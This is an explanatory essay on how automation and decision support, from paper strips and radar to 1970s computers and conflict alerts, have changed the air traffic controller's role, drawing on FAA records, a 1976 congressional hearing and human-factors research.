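# How AI decision support changes the human operator's role in high-stakes control

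## What an air traffic controller does, and which parts a tool can take over

Air traffic controllers prevent aircraft from colliding and keep traffic moving in good order. They work in airport towers and control centres, where they follow traffic on displays and give pilots instructions by radio. Like airline pilots and nuclear power station operators, they control a dangerous process that continues while they decide what to do. Engineers have spent decades adding decision support to such jobs, in the form of tools that gather information, predict, warn or recommend while a person still decides. The latest tools use artificial intelligence. Many people believe the tools take over the handling of information and leave the operator free for larger decisions. Sceptics reply that the operator ends up watching a machine, or does the same job with more aircraft to look after.

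### Sectors, clearances and separation

Each controller works one block of airspace, called a sector. In the United States, 22 en-route centres look after aircraft between airports, and each centre divides its region into sectors by geography and altitude, according to AVweb's *Air Route Traffic Control*. A long flight crosses many sectors, and at every boundary one controller passes the aircraft to the next in a handover, or "handoff" in American usage. The new controller takes over both the aircraft's identity on the radar display and radio contact with its pilot, according to *handoff*, a glossary entry from Brazil's aviation regulator, ANAC, that repeats the American definition.

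*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the controller's job as NATS, a British air traffic service, teaches it to new trainees. Before an aircraft crosses from one sector to the next, the two sectors agree on the point and level at which it will cross, and they then keep to that agreement. A controller therefore cannot solve a problem by sending an aircraft over the border at whatever level is convenient.

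Controllers direct aircraft by issuing clearances, which are instructions or permissions to a pilot, such as a new level or heading. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and runs the country's air traffic control. Under the FAA's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2026), a pilot may not deviate from a clearance except in an emergency or after obtaining a new one. The pilot keeps final authority over the aircraft, though, and must ask for a different clearance if the first would put it in danger. Controllers therefore never operate an aircraft directly, and each of their decisions reaches it through a trained pilot who can object.

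Most clearances serve separation, the minimum distance that controllers must keep between aircraft. The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* sets it at 5 nautical miles horizontally for most en-route traffic below 60,000 feet, and at 3 miles in much of the airspace near airports. The vertical minimum in the FAA's *Section 5. Altitude Assignment and Verification* is 1,000 feet up to about 41,000 feet and generally 2,000 feet above that. Controllers need to maintain only one of these minimums, so an aircraft may pass directly over another if the vertical gap is large enough. Two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each close 16 nautical miles every minute, so they would close a 5-mile gap in under 20 seconds.

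NATS teaches controllers to go beyond the minimum. Carvell and colleagues describe a fail-safe method in which the controller tries to leave the traffic in a state that would stay safe even if no further instruction came. This gives some protection if the radio frequency is blocked, the controller is distracted, or a tool stops working.

### Who decides, and how far ahead

Two people often share a sector. The radar controller talks to the pilots and handles the next few minutes of traffic. The planning controller, whom the FAA calls the radar associate, coordinates with neighbouring sectors and looks at traffic still on its way. Their duties overlap. Under the FAA's *Section 10. Team Position Responsibilities*, the whole team is responsible for the sector, and the tasks stay the same whether one, two or three people do them. Ensuring separation between aircraft is the first duty listed for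 both controllers, and both may issue instructions.

Only the planner's list includes using EDST, the FAA's En Route Decision Support Tool, to plan and organise the flow of traffic. Four of the twelve entries on the radar controller's list are about keeping the display, the flight strips (slips that carry each flight's details) and the computer's records consistent with the traffic and with each other. Some of that work exists only because the computer's records have to be updated.

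A traffic manager balances traffic across many sectors hours in advance and does not separate individual aircraft. The FAA's *Section 1. Organizational Missions* assigns this balancing of demand against capacity to a national command centre and to smaller units with their own areas. When bad weather, an equipment failure or a closed runway affects an airport, specialists at the centre adjust traffic to what the system can still handle, according to State Aviation Journal's *ATC System Command Center Balances Demand with Capacity*. The FAA's *Chapter 11. Traffic Management Procedures* describes controllers as integral to carrying out traffic managers' plans. For example, according to the FAA glossary, traffic managers can draw up new routes for a set of aircraft already in the air and send the routes electronically to the sectors, whose controllers execute them.

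Tactical decisions solve a problem minutes away with an instruction to one aircraft. Strategic decisions arrange traffic earlier so that fewer such problems arise. The terms are not used consistently, however. The FAA's glossary classes the command centre as a tactical operations facility and calls those new routes tactical, although both look strategic by the definition above. Anyone who claims that a job has become strategic should therefore state how many minutes ahead a decision must be made to count as strategic.

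### Supervising a machine, and knowing what is going on

In supervisory control, a person sets goals, watches a machine carry them out, and steps in when needed. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, reserved the strict sense of the term for cases in which a computer closes the control loop by measuring the process and acting on it, while the person reprogrammes it from time to time. An airline pilot using the autopilot fits this definition exactly, but a radar controller fits it poorly, because the controller composes the clearances and pilots fly the aircraft. Carvell and colleagues still call air traffic control a manual task. They report that the tools in operation around the world flag possible conflicts and predict flight paths, but that none suggests what to do about them. This is a sweeping claim about many countries' systems, made by a team that develops software agents to fill the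 gap.

Controlling and supervising both depend on situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. For example, a controller needs to know an aircraft's current level, that it is blocking another aircraft's climb, and where both will be in five minutes. A display can provide the first of these without the other two.

### Four functions and one crossing conflict

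The word "automation" suggests an all-or-nothing matter. The definition in the FAA's *Chapter 3 Automation* (2003), part of a design standard for human factors, comes close to that: a device independently accomplishes a function that a person used to carry out. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed a finer division into four functions:

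- information acquisition, which is sensing and collecting data;
- information analysis, which is working out what the data imply, predictions included;
- decision selection, which is choosing among possible actions;
- action implementation, which is carrying out the choice.

Each function can be automated to a different degree, from not at all to fully. Earlier writers had sorted whole tasks into those that suit people and those that suit machines (the "Fitts list"), or had rated an entire system on one scale. Sheridan and William Verplank devised the best-known scale. Its ten levels range from a computer that offers no help, through one that suggests an action and waits for approval, to one that acts without involving the person. A single rating can't adequately describe a system whose sensing is almost fully automatic but whose choices are all made by a person.

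A crossing conflict shows what it means for a tool to take over one function. Carvell and colleagues illustrate NATS training with two imaginary flights, BAW123 and AEU666. Suppose, with numbers invented for this example, that BAW123 is climbing from 30,000 to 36,000 feet while AEU666 flies level at 34,000 feet on a track at right angles. Both move at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. BAW123 is 40 nautical miles from the point where the tracks cross, and AEU666 is 44 nautical miles from it.

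A person or a tool must first collect these facts. Without radar, pilots report their positions by radio and the controller writes them down. With radar, a display shows each aircraft's position and altitude.

The next step is analysis, which means working out whether the two aircraft will pass too close. If they fly at equal speeds and cross at a right angle, their closest approach is the difference between their distances to the crossing point, divided by the square root of two. Here that is 4 ÷ 1.41, or 2.8 miles, a little over five minutes from now. If BAW123 is passing 34,000 feet at about that time, they will be less than 5 miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically. A controller can judge this by eye. An automatic warning called a conflict alert would sound about two minutes before they lost separation, and a conflict probe, which predicts conflicts many minutes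 ahead, could list the pair earlier.

An earlier warning gives the controller more time to act but is more often wrong, because errors in predicted position grow with time. If wind changes an aircraft's ground speed by 5 per cent, its predicted position is wrong by 2 miles after five minutes and by 8 miles after twenty, which is more than the minimum separation between aircraft.

The controller must then choose between at least two options. The first is to stop BAW123's climb at 33,000 feet until the two aircraft have crossed. This is safe immediately, but it keeps BAW123 below the level its pilots want. The second is to let the climb continue and turn AEU666 slightly so that it passes further behind. To keep the aircraft 5 miles apart, their distances to the crossing point must differ by about 7 miles instead of 4, so the turn must delay AEU666 by roughly 3 miles, or less than half a minute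 of flying. NATS uses the first kind of solution to illustrate safety and the second to illustrate effective controlling. A tool could list both options, recommend one, or choose one and give the controller a few seconds to veto it.

Finally, the controller speaks the clearance, listens to the pilot read it back and enters the change in the computer. A machine could instead transmit the clearance as text, either when the controller presses a key or automatically. Somebody then has to check that AEU666 actually turns, which is information acquisition again.

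Handing one of these functions to a machine changes the adjacent ones. With a conflict probe, the controller no longer has to find pairs of aircraft on conflicting paths, but must judge whether a predicted conflict is real and worth acting on. Parasuraman and colleagues argued more generally that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

It is more doubtful whether their model can predict the change. Drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, Jamieson and Skraaning report that models of this family did little to predict how well operators and machines performed together. Their criticism is more a caution than a refutation, because they cited a then-unpublished analysis and process control differs from air traffic control. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than he expected. The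 four functions are useful for describing what a tool does, but much less useful for predicting how its user will cope.

### Three readings of the operator's changing role

The claim that tools move the operator from processing information toward strategic decisions owes much of its appeal to the experience of airline pilots. Boy (2020), in *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years*, writes that the highly automated airliners of the late 1980s changed the pilot's job radically, "from control to management". Pilots who had controlled the aircraft's path now managed the systems that controlled it. Boy explains this change using Captain Etienne Tarnowski's four loops of automation. The autopilot's loop runs in about half a second, guidance in about 15 seconds, navigation in about a minute, and air traffic management in about ten minutes. In this scheme, machines take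 over the fast loops first, and people move to the slower ones.

Boy describes a change that has already happened to pilots and one that has yet to reach controllers. He divides controllers' history into three phases. At first they had to guess both where aircraft were and where they would be. Radar then showed them current positions, but they still had to guess future ones. In the third phase, trajectory management, they would know both. He places today's controllers in the second phase. It is also not obvious that managing systems is strategic work, since a pilot who programmes a flight computer and checks its work may be making no larger decisions than before.

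The tools may instead have made the operator a monitor. Some of Boy's own history fits this reading, since he describes pilots going from controlling flight parameters to supervising how the autopilot held them. People in that position may end up out of the loop, unable to take over well because the machine has been doing the work.

Others hold that the work stayed tactical while traffic grew. In their view, when a tool saves the controller some effort on each aircraft, managers assign more aircraft, and the controller is as busy as before giving the same kinds of instruction. Managers can do this by redrawing sector boundaries, since traffic volume is one of the factors that determine a sector's size in the FAA's *Part 2. AIR ROUTE TRAFFIC CONTROL CENTERS*.

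Job descriptions can't show whether a tool makes controllers more strategic, turns them into monitors, or leaves their work tactical. They describe what Boy calls the task, which is what the operator is told to do, and the question is about the activity, which is what the operator actually does. The timing of clearances would be good evidence. If controllers became more strategic, a growing share of their instructions should come well before a predicted conflict, with fewer late turns per aircraft. If they became monitors, they should issue fewer instructions, spend the freed time checking the tool, and do badly when it fails without warning. If the work stayed tactical, the mix of instructions should stay about the same, but each controller should handle more aircraft.

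Two complications remain. Strategic work might grow in the traffic manager's room while the radar controller's work stays the same, so that the organisation shifts but no individual does. A machine may also take over a tactical decision entirely, which none of the three readings describes especially well. Boy's example is TCAS, the collision-avoidance computer aboard aircraft. It orders pilots to climb or descend, and so moved authority from the ground to the aircraft and from people to a machine.

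### Why air traffic control is the main case

According to Carvell and colleagues, researchers have tried to automate air traffic control for more than five decades. People have kept responsibility for separation throughout, and researchers have therefore developed many tools around one fairly stable task. Separation minima are exact numbers, so investigators can count breaches. Training is also standardised enough to serve as a test. The first NATS course for en-route controllers lasts five months and includes about 30 simulator exercises, which instructors grade on six competencies.

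Air traffic control has limits as a case because controllers rarely supervise a machine in Sheridan's strict sense. Cockpits and power-station control rooms are closer examples. Studies of air traffic control also vary in how closely they resemble the job. Carvell and colleagues complain that academic studies simplify the problem to suit the technology being tested, so much that the task is no longer the one controllers perform. They are promoting an assessment method of their own, but their complaint is fair for any result from a simplified simulator. Their own exercises come from a course on which trainees still use a radar display and paper flight strips, two of the oldest aids in the trade.

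## 1930s to 1950s: from paper strips to radar

Paper strips came into use before radar. From the mid-1930s until well into the 1950s, most controllers of traffic between airports could not see the aircraft they kept apart. They collected position reports, worked out where each aircraft would be next, and left large gaps between aircraft in case they were wrong. Controllers call this procedural control.

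Airlines started controlling air traffic between airports to stop near misses. In 1935 nobody did this, so flights reached busy airports at random and competed for the same airspace in cloud. An official reported as many as 15 aircraft circling Newark at once, some low on fuel, and airline dispatchers in Chicago began exchanging position reports on their own initiative. Airlines then set up joint control units at Newark, Chicago and Cleveland, which the federal government took over in July 1936. This account comes from Nick Komons, the FAA's historian, in the agency's staff magazine, FAA World (1985).

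### Control without radar

The controllers in these units could not talk to pilots directly. A pilot radioed his position to an operator at his airline, who relayed it to the controller by telephone or telegraph, according to the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey's *Flashback* (2016). Reports from private and military aircraft came through government radio stations. The controller wrote each report on a wall-sized blackboard and then moved a marker across a large table map. Controllers called the markers shrimp boats, after their shape. Each marker's pointed end showed the direction of flight, and its clip held a slip of paper with the flight's identity, departure time and altitude.

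According to Domogala's *On the Origin of Strips*, new reports came in every 15 minutes. A Douglas DC-3 airliner cruising at 182 miles per hour flew about 45 miles in that time, so the marker mostly showed where the aircraft had been. Controllers measured distances on the map with dividers to calculate when the aircraft would pass the next radio fix, a point that pilots could recognise with their navigation receivers.

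Controllers estimated each flight's progress through their sector, wrote it on a paper strip, posted the strip on a board and passed the data to the next sector, according to the historian Joseph Garonzik in FAA World (1985). The standard strip was about nine inches long, according to Invention & Technology's *The Antique Machines Your Life Depends On*. It had boxes for the flight number, aircraft type, departure airport and time, route, airspeed, requested altitude and destination. Controllers arranged the strips on a rack by altitude and speed, and rearranged them as the traffic changed. The map was flat, so they relied on the stacked strips for a three-dimensional picture, as AVweb's *ATC History* explains.

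Keeping the board in order was a chore even with little traffic. One early controller, Lee Warren, built a blackboard out of removable slats, with pins to hold them and a foot treadle to lift the column, so that he could keep flights in sequence. A flight-progress board by another controller, John Huber, eventually replaced the blackboard.

An example with invented figures shows how strips revealed a conflict. A flight reports over one fix at 2:05 and will cross a second fix 60 miles further on. At 180 miles per hour that takes 20 minutes, so the controller writes 2:25 on its strip. Another flight at the same altitude, on a crossing airway, is due over the second fix at 2:29. The controller has seen neither aircraft, but can find the conflict 20 minutes ahead by comparing the times and altitudes on the two strips.

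Garonzik gives the usual gap between airliners at the same altitude as 10 minutes or more. Four minutes is too little because wind can nearly eliminate it. If the wind slows the first flight by 20 miles per hour, that flight reaches the fix two and a half minutes late. If it also speeds up the second by the same amount over its last 60 miles, that flight arrives two minutes early, and the two cross the fix half a minute apart.

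The 10-minute gap took up a lot of airspace, and faster aircraft needed more of it. The gap was 30 miles for a DC-3 and 44 miles for the DC-6 of 1947, which cruised at 265 miles per hour.

When controllers found a conflict, they telephoned the airline's dispatcher, who told the pilot to change altitude, circle a fix, or look out for another aircraft. In the example, the second flight would have to circle for at least six minutes. Changing altitude was simpler, but every flight eventually had to descend through levels that others were using. Controllers worked out rules for these descents, again using position reports.

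All of this depended on messages getting through. Emerson Mehrling, who began as a controller in the 1930s, recalled losing contact with 18 bombers heading for the New York area during the war. Controllers could only warn civil pilots that the bombers were somewhere in the overcast.

### What early radar changed

The Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA), a predecessor of the FAA, unveiled a radar-equipped control tower at Indianapolis in May 1946, using converted war-surplus equipment. Radar spread slowly, and by 1955, Garonzik reports, the country had 32 airport surveillance radars and only two long-range radars for en-route traffic. In June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. A month later, Congress voted money for 82 long-range radars, and 20 were working by May 1960. Airport controllers therefore had radar well before most en-route controllers.

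Radar measures how long a radio echo takes to return and which direction it comes from. An aircraft appeared on the screen as a blip with a glowing trail, from which the controller could judge its direction and speed. The blip did not show the flight's identity or altitude. To identify a flight, the controller had the pilot make a manoeuvre, such as a turn, and watched for the blip that moved the same way.

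The controller then had to remember which blip was which. Shrimp boats moved from the map to the radar screen, now as plastic tabs marked with flight numbers. A photograph from the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Air traffic controllers in 1955* shows controllers in Washington using surplus Navy equipment with a horizontal display. They pushed the tabs across it by hand as the blips moved. Altitudes and routes still came from the strips. In the late 1950s engineers began developing a radar system that used a transponder, a device aboard the aircraft that transmits a reply to the radar's signal. A controller could ask the pilot to make the blip brighten briefly, which identified it in seconds without a manoeuvre.

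Radar also gave controllers a more precise way to move aircraft. Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, edited a study of the air navigation and traffic control system that ten psychologists wrote for the Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning the system's future. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) describes the older method near airports as coarse. Controllers had aircraft make complete turns, sent them to another fix, or held them in a stack, one above another, and usually moved only one aircraft at a time from one layer to the next. Delays occasionally reached several hours. With radar, a controller could instead give a pilot a heading to fly, a practice known as vectoring, and a small turn could replace a full circle. The psychologists called experience with such methods in Chicago and on the Berlin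 Airlift, the supply of West Berlin by air in 1948 and 1949, highly encouraging.

During the airlift, aircraft took off for Berlin 3 or 4 minutes apart, compared with 10 minutes under ordinary procedural control. Radar doesn't explain the whole difference, because the airlift was a special operation with a steady stream of aircraft bound for one city. Fitts and a colleague found that the main limit on traffic was the pilots' inability to hold the takeoff interval along the corridors. Most people they interviewed did not blame the approach radar.

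Garonzik likewise explains that radar in general promised smaller gaps because controllers could measure actual distances instead of estimating them. Today's American en-route minimum, a later standard, is 5 nautical miles, which a DC-3 would have covered in just under two minutes. The two flights in the example, four minutes apart on crossing airways, would pass about 7 nautical miles from each other if they kept to their times, so under a 5-mile minimum the controller would only need to watch them.

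### Planning ahead or stepping in

Boy writes that radar left controllers only future positions to guess. This is broadly right, although the first radars showed an aircraft's position without identifying it or giving its altitude. If tools move people from processing information toward strategic decisions, radar should have given controllers more time to plan by removing so much guesswork.

There is little sign that radar relieved controllers of routine information processing. According to Garonzik, controllers who had radar around the start of the jet age still spent 75 per cent of their time talking on the radio, preparing strips and marking shrimp boats, the tabs they moved along with the radar blips. He does not explain how the figure was calculated, so it is best treated as a rough indication, but it suggests that controllers were mostly processing information. Radar had also added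 some of this work, since controllers now had to identify blips and move the tabs to follow them.

Radar also let controllers make decisions about separation later. A procedural controller had to plan well ahead because the next report might be 15 minutes away, instructions went through a dispatcher, and a mistake could go unnoticed until the aircraft met. A controller with radar could wait to see whether two aircraft were really converging and then turn one of them. Waiting was often the better choice, since winds and delays would remove many conflicts that looked likely on the strips, but it meant deciding a few minutes ahead instead of perhaps 20.

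So radar made keeping aircraft apart more tactical. Two things weaken this conclusion a little. Procedural controllers also issued instructions to single aircraft, so the methods differed more in timing than in the kind of instruction. The conclusion is also based on what each method required or allowed, and a count of how many minutes before a conflict controllers acted, with and without radar, would be much better evidence.

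Radio also contributed to this change. Airport controllers had been able to talk to pilots since the 1930s, but en-route controllers first got direct radio contact in 1949, at Chicago, and not all centres had it until 1955. A heading is of little use if a dispatcher has to relay it, because the aircraft keeps moving in the meantime. The psychologists in Fitts's group called voice equipment one of the weakest links in the system, based partly on a survey of 60 controllers.

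The same group considered a much more strategic system, in which planners could in principle schedule each flight from take-off to landing so that aircraft arrived in an orderly sequence. The group thought that a more precise en-route system was certainly possible and that some control of take-off times would be necessary. But flight times were too hard to predict for departure schedules alone to deliver aircraft to a runway one or two minutes apart. The group therefore recommended better tactical control. It expected the greatest gains of the next decade to come from control within 30 to 50 miles of the airport, where controllers could put aircraft in order as they arrived.

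Traffic growth made that kind of control attractive. Domestic airline passengers increased from 6.7 million in 1945 to 38 million in 1955. When the CAA tried compulsory control using procedural methods, the gaps between aircraft wasted too much airspace for the growing traffic. These reasons for wanting radar fit the view that tools leave the work tactical while traffic increases. They do not show that each controller ended up handling more aircraft, because the CAA was also adding centres and towers.

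### The 1951 report and the Fitts list

Fitts and his colleagues also asked what people should do in a future control system. They considered four arrangements: fully automatic control, automatic control with a human monitor, semi-automatic control in which people performed critical functions, and control by people with better tools for analysing, sending and displaying data. They wrote that if machines did most of the work and people kept certain critical functions, research on people would have to concentrate on reasoning, judgment, planning and decision making. This is an early form of the claim that automation leaves people with the higher-level work, although they offered it as one possibility among several.

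They were much less hopeful about people as monitors. They urged "great caution" in assuming that a person could watch a complex automatic machine and take over when it broke down. A controller could not decide well in an emergency without already understanding the current and recent traffic. Skills would also fade with disuse, as when a pilot relied too much on the autopilot. They wanted people to have active tasks, and suggested that engineers consider having machines monitor people instead and stop them from making dangerous mistakes.

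The group knew that this was expert judgment. They listed as a hypothesis the idea that people cannot efficiently monitor automatic equipment, and proposed testing it where people already worked as monitors, such as power plants and military lookout posts. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, wrote in his foreword that readers might dispute the point and that research could settle it.

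The report is best known for a list of what people and machines each did better. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce its eleven statements, which in substance are these:

| People appeared better at | Machines appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
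| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

The group was cautious about using the list simply to give each function to whichever side does it better. They compared people with "present-day machines", admitted that they could not foresee what engineers might build, and recognised that cost, training and maintenance of skills could also matter.

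Critics have attacked both the comparison and its use. In 1963, Jordan accepted the facts in such lists but thought comparing people with machines was the wrong approach. He argued that anyone who describes a person's work in a machine's terms will end up designing a machine to replace the person. He and many later writers preferred to ask how people and machines complement each other. Hancock and Scallen objected in 1996 that designers never know enough about future situations to describe every task in the list's terms. Others pointed out that a fixed division of tasks ignores the possibility of passing a task back and forth as the workload changes.

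Dekker and Woods made a more basic objection in 2002, that people and computers do not have fixed strengths and weaknesses which a designer can trade against each other. When a machine takes over part of a job, the rest of the job changes, and people then show new strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. Fitts himself had turned against the list by 1962, when he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

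De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as a scientific theory. They argue that it is plausible, simple, easy to understand and widely applicable, and that it captures the main regularity in automation, that machines get the functions they perform better than people. They accept that some of the eleven statements no longer hold because machines have improved so much. They also say critics overlook the rest of the report, which warns about monitoring, lost skills and taking over in an emergency.

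They are persuasive about the warnings, but less so about the list. They treat it as a theory by saying that it is meant to explain decisions engineers have already made, not to guide new ones. Yet the first research objective in the 1951 report was to find principles for deciding what people and machines should do. The theory also risks being circular. If the evidence that a machine is better at a task is that engineers automated it, the theory can't be proved wrong. It needs a separate measure of how well people and machines perform the task.

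The first decade of radar supports Dekker and Woods's account of what happens to the operator. Radar showed an aircraft's position better than a telephoned report did, but it also changed the rest of the controllers' work. They now had to identify blips and move tabs, and they could intervene later than before. The eleven statements would not have led a designer to expect these changes.

The list is more useful as a guide to which tasks engineers would want to automate. Updating a strip, calculating an arrival time and keeping a label next to a moving blip all belong in the machine's column because they are routine, repetitive or computational. At the end of the 1950s, controllers still did much of this work by hand.

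## 1960s and 1970s: computerised flight data and conflict alerts

Engineers began handing this clerical work to computers in the 1960s. An experimental system at Atlanta's airport, a basic computer linked to a single radar, put labels next to the blips. David Thomas, the FAA's deputy administrator, then ordered the same equipment for a new radar centre in New York that brought together the radar controllers for La Guardia, Kennedy and Newark airports. According to Invention & Technology, without the labels the controllers would have been swamped with blips when viewing the whole metropolitan area.

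Computers in the en-route centres handled flight plans first. They stored the plans, exchanged them with airport towers and printed strips for the controllers. From 1974 the FAA added radar data, and by the start of 1976 computers handled both in all 20 centres in the contiguous United States.

### What the computers took over

The fullest account of how this changed controllers' work comes from a congressional subcommittee hearing in Indianapolis in October 1976, held after repeated computer failures at the en-route centre there. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Unscheduled Outages in FAA's Air Traffic Control Radar Data Processing System* (1976) contains testimony from FAA managers and two controllers, and written statements from more than a dozen other controllers. The evidence is weighted towards complaints, since the hearing was about failures at one centre and one of the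 two controllers who testified, Peter Foltz, chaired the local safety committee of the controllers' union. But the managers and controllers largely agreed about what the machines did.

Five long-range radars served Indianapolis. The older system, known as broadband, used unlabelled blips and plastic markers. In the new system, known as narrowband, the radar sites sent digital data to an IBM 9020 computer, which merged it into one picture, tracked the aircraft and worked out what each controller's display should show. Each tracked aircraft now had a label on the screen with its identity, speed and, if its transponder reported it, altitude.

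Kenneth Patterson, an FAA regional manager, listed the work this saved. Controllers no longer had to write out markers and push them across the screen. They made fewer radio calls because they could read an aircraft's altitude instead of asking for it. The computer also transferred aircraft between sectors automatically, which reduced coordination between them. The controller or an assistant still updated the strips by hand throughout the flight.

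The computer also gave controllers more work. Dave Morton, an Indianapolis controller, told the magazine *Computerworld* about a console with 128 buttons and perhaps 500 functions. He was supposed to get six hours of hands-on training but got one and a quarter. Controllers also told the magazine that two people used to watch the aircraft on the screen, but now only one did because the other was busy with the computer.

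Controllers agreed that they could handle more traffic. Jimmy Hines, one of the controllers who sent statements to the House Committee on Government Operations, wrote that the narrowband system was meant to reduce their workload and let each of them handle more aircraft. The extra capacity came from spending less time on each aircraft, since the spacing between aircraft was no closer than before. Controllers kept them 5 nautical miles apart on the new system, and on the old one they had used 5 miles or, close to the radar antenna, 3.

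The controllers' testimony fits the view that tools leave the work tactical while traffic grows. They described using the saved effort to handle more aircraft, and none described using it to make earlier or larger decisions. This support is limited, because nobody at the hearing gave counts of aircraft per controller before and after the change, or asked what controllers did in quiet moments. James Logan, the other controller who testified, did mention planning for aircraft that had not yet arrived, which he said he could return to only after recovering from a failure.

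### When the computer failed

Between 1 June and 10 July 1976, the Indianapolis system had 97 interruptions of less than a minute and 29 longer ones, or about three a day. Software caused 15 of the longer ones, and power problems after a lightning strike caused seven. FAA managers thought the centre was fairly typical, apart from the weeks after the lightning.

When the labels disappeared, the controller could bring up the old broadband picture by pressing a button. Foltz's complaint was that this picture was available at once but not usable at once. To control traffic with it, the controller had to:

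- decide whether to switch at all or wait for the computer to recover;
- pull the heavy display down from upright to horizontal, because the plastic markers would not stay on an upright screen;
- radio the aircraft to change their transponder codes, since the old display could not properly show many of the codes that the computer used;
- work out again which blip was which, and write a marker for each;
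- arrange handovers to and from other sectors by voice.

Logan estimated that he could lower the display in 15 to 20 seconds, during which he could not control aircraft. Foltz estimated that it took 10 to 15 seconds to write a marker, find the aircraft and identify it. At that rate, 25 aircraft would take about four to six minutes, in which a jet at 480 knots flies roughly 33 to 50 nautical miles.

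The work could also distract controllers from the traffic. Michael Roll was handling about ten aircraft when the system failed. Busy in one corner of his sector, he forgot to change the code of a southbound flight, so the old display did not readily show it. He found it later because its paper strip was still on the board, showing a requested altitude change that he had never issued. The change was meant to keep the flight away from another aircraft, and Roll credited luck with keeping the two apart.

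FAA managers denied that any of this reduced safety. Warren Sharp, who directed the agency's technical facilities, pointed out that the radar picture refreshed only every 10 to 12 seconds, so a break of a few seconds made little difference. During longer breaks, controllers could fall back on the broadband system and then the strips. Patterson had looked through records of past errors and found no sign that interruptions had caused them. He also described the lightning strike of 29 June, which disabled both radar displays while 109 aircraft were in the centre's airspace. Only five were in potential conflict, and controllers separated those with three clearances.

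His figures suggest that a controller who loses the picture for a minute will usually do so without harm, because at any given moment most aircraft are not about to meet another one. They are less reassuring about a failure at the wrong moment, which is what worried the controllers. Several of their statements describe a failure just after they had turned one aircraft to pass a few miles behind another. One controller, who had planned a gap of five to seven miles, did not know for about ten seconds how far apart the two aircraft were, though they passed safely.

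Controllers adapted in ways that lost some of the computer's benefit. Logan began leaving more than the 5-mile minimum between aircraft in case the display failed. When the screen went blank, others waited, hoping it would soon return, because most interruptions were short and the changeover was laborious. Waiting was sensible on average, but it meant that they started the changeover late when a failure was long.

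Controllers also needed skill to cope with an outage. Ronald Keller described a morning in September 1976 when the system stayed down for longer than the promised two minutes as traffic was building. He and his colleague, who each had ten years' experience, coped by stopping automatic departures from Indianapolis and neglecting some of Keller's normal duties. He thought that controllers with little experience of broadband could have been in serious trouble on such a day. The FAA had each controller practise on the old system about once a week while the computer was down for maintenance, but this was in the early hours, when there was little traffic. Patterson acknowledged that no formal training covered the changeover itself, and Richard Tempero, a member of the subcommittee's staff, criticised the managers for talking about the equipment and hardly at all about the people.

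The 1951 report by Fitts and his colleagues had warned that a person could not take over in an emergency without already understanding the traffic. These controllers understood it because they had issued every clearance themselves, but they still struggled when they lost the labels they had come to rely on for each aircraft's identity and altitude. An operator can therefore have trouble taking over even from a machine that only kept records.

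In 1976 the FAA awarded Raytheon an $11.2 million contract for a better backup system, which would show labels when the main computer failed so that controllers would no longer need the markers. The agency expected phasing out broadband everywhere to take six years.

### Errors that looked like normal operation

At least a blank screen is obvious. The controllers also described failures that looked like normal operation, and these took longer to notice.

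One failure was a frozen display. The screen was supposed to show a message when it stopped updating, but Ronald Busch and Duane Kustard wrote that the message seldom appeared and that controllers sometimes did not realise they were looking at old positions. Because the screen normally changed only every 10 to 12 seconds, a still picture did not immediately look suspicious. Logan's first clue was usually the stopped clock at the top of the screen. James Dawson learned of one such failure when the controller at the next position exclaimed that something was wrong.

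An aircraft's label could also disappear while the rest of the system kept working. Chester Groce learned that he had lost one only when the pilot radioed him, and his assistant then remembered accepting the flight from Washington. Shortly before, Groce had sent another aircraft down to the unlabelled flight's cruising altitude, about 30 miles from where the label disappeared.

The merged radar picture could contain a kind of error that the old single-radar pictures could not. In September 1976 a supervisor reported an Indianapolis controller for letting two aircraft pass too close. Controllers at the Cleveland centre, watching the same aircraft, said the two had never appeared less than 5 miles apart. The Indianapolis controller suspected that positions shifted by as much as 1.8 miles, more than a third of the 5-mile minimum, where the computer switched from one radar to another. Several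 days later, staff saw targets in that area jump by 4 or 5 miles.

In these cases people discovered the error through a clock, a pilot's call, a colleague or another centre's display, all of which were separate from the faulty data. The cases include only errors that someone noticed, so they don't show how many went undetected. But they suggest that looking harder at the screen was not a dependable way to find its faults, and that controllers benefited from separate sources of information, such as the paper strips.

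### The conflict alert

Once a computer held the position, altitude and speed of every tracked aircraft, it could check them against each other. By 9 January 1976 the FAA had a conflict alert working at all 20 centres, according to Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008), a blog post that reprints entries from the agency's chronology. The program projected the path of every aircraft in a sector two minutes ahead. If two paths came closer than both the horizontal and the vertical separation minimums, the program made both aircraft's labels flash, and the controller could radio instructions to the pilots. At first it worked only above 18,000 feet, but by December 1978 all the centres were using it down to the ground. A similar alert for busy airport areas started at Houston in January 1978, and 62 designated airport facilities had it by April 1980.

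The distance at which the labels start flashing depends on how fast the aircraft are approaching each other. Two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each close 32 nautical miles in two minutes, so with a 5-mile minimum, their labels should start flashing when they are about 37 miles apart. A jet flying at 500 knots behind another at 480 knots, at the same altitude, gains only two-thirds of a mile in two minutes, so the labels flash when the gap is about 5.7 miles. In both cases the controller has two minutes before separation is lost. If nobody acts, the head-on pair will meet about 19 seconds after that, while the overtaking jet will take another 15 minutes to catch up.

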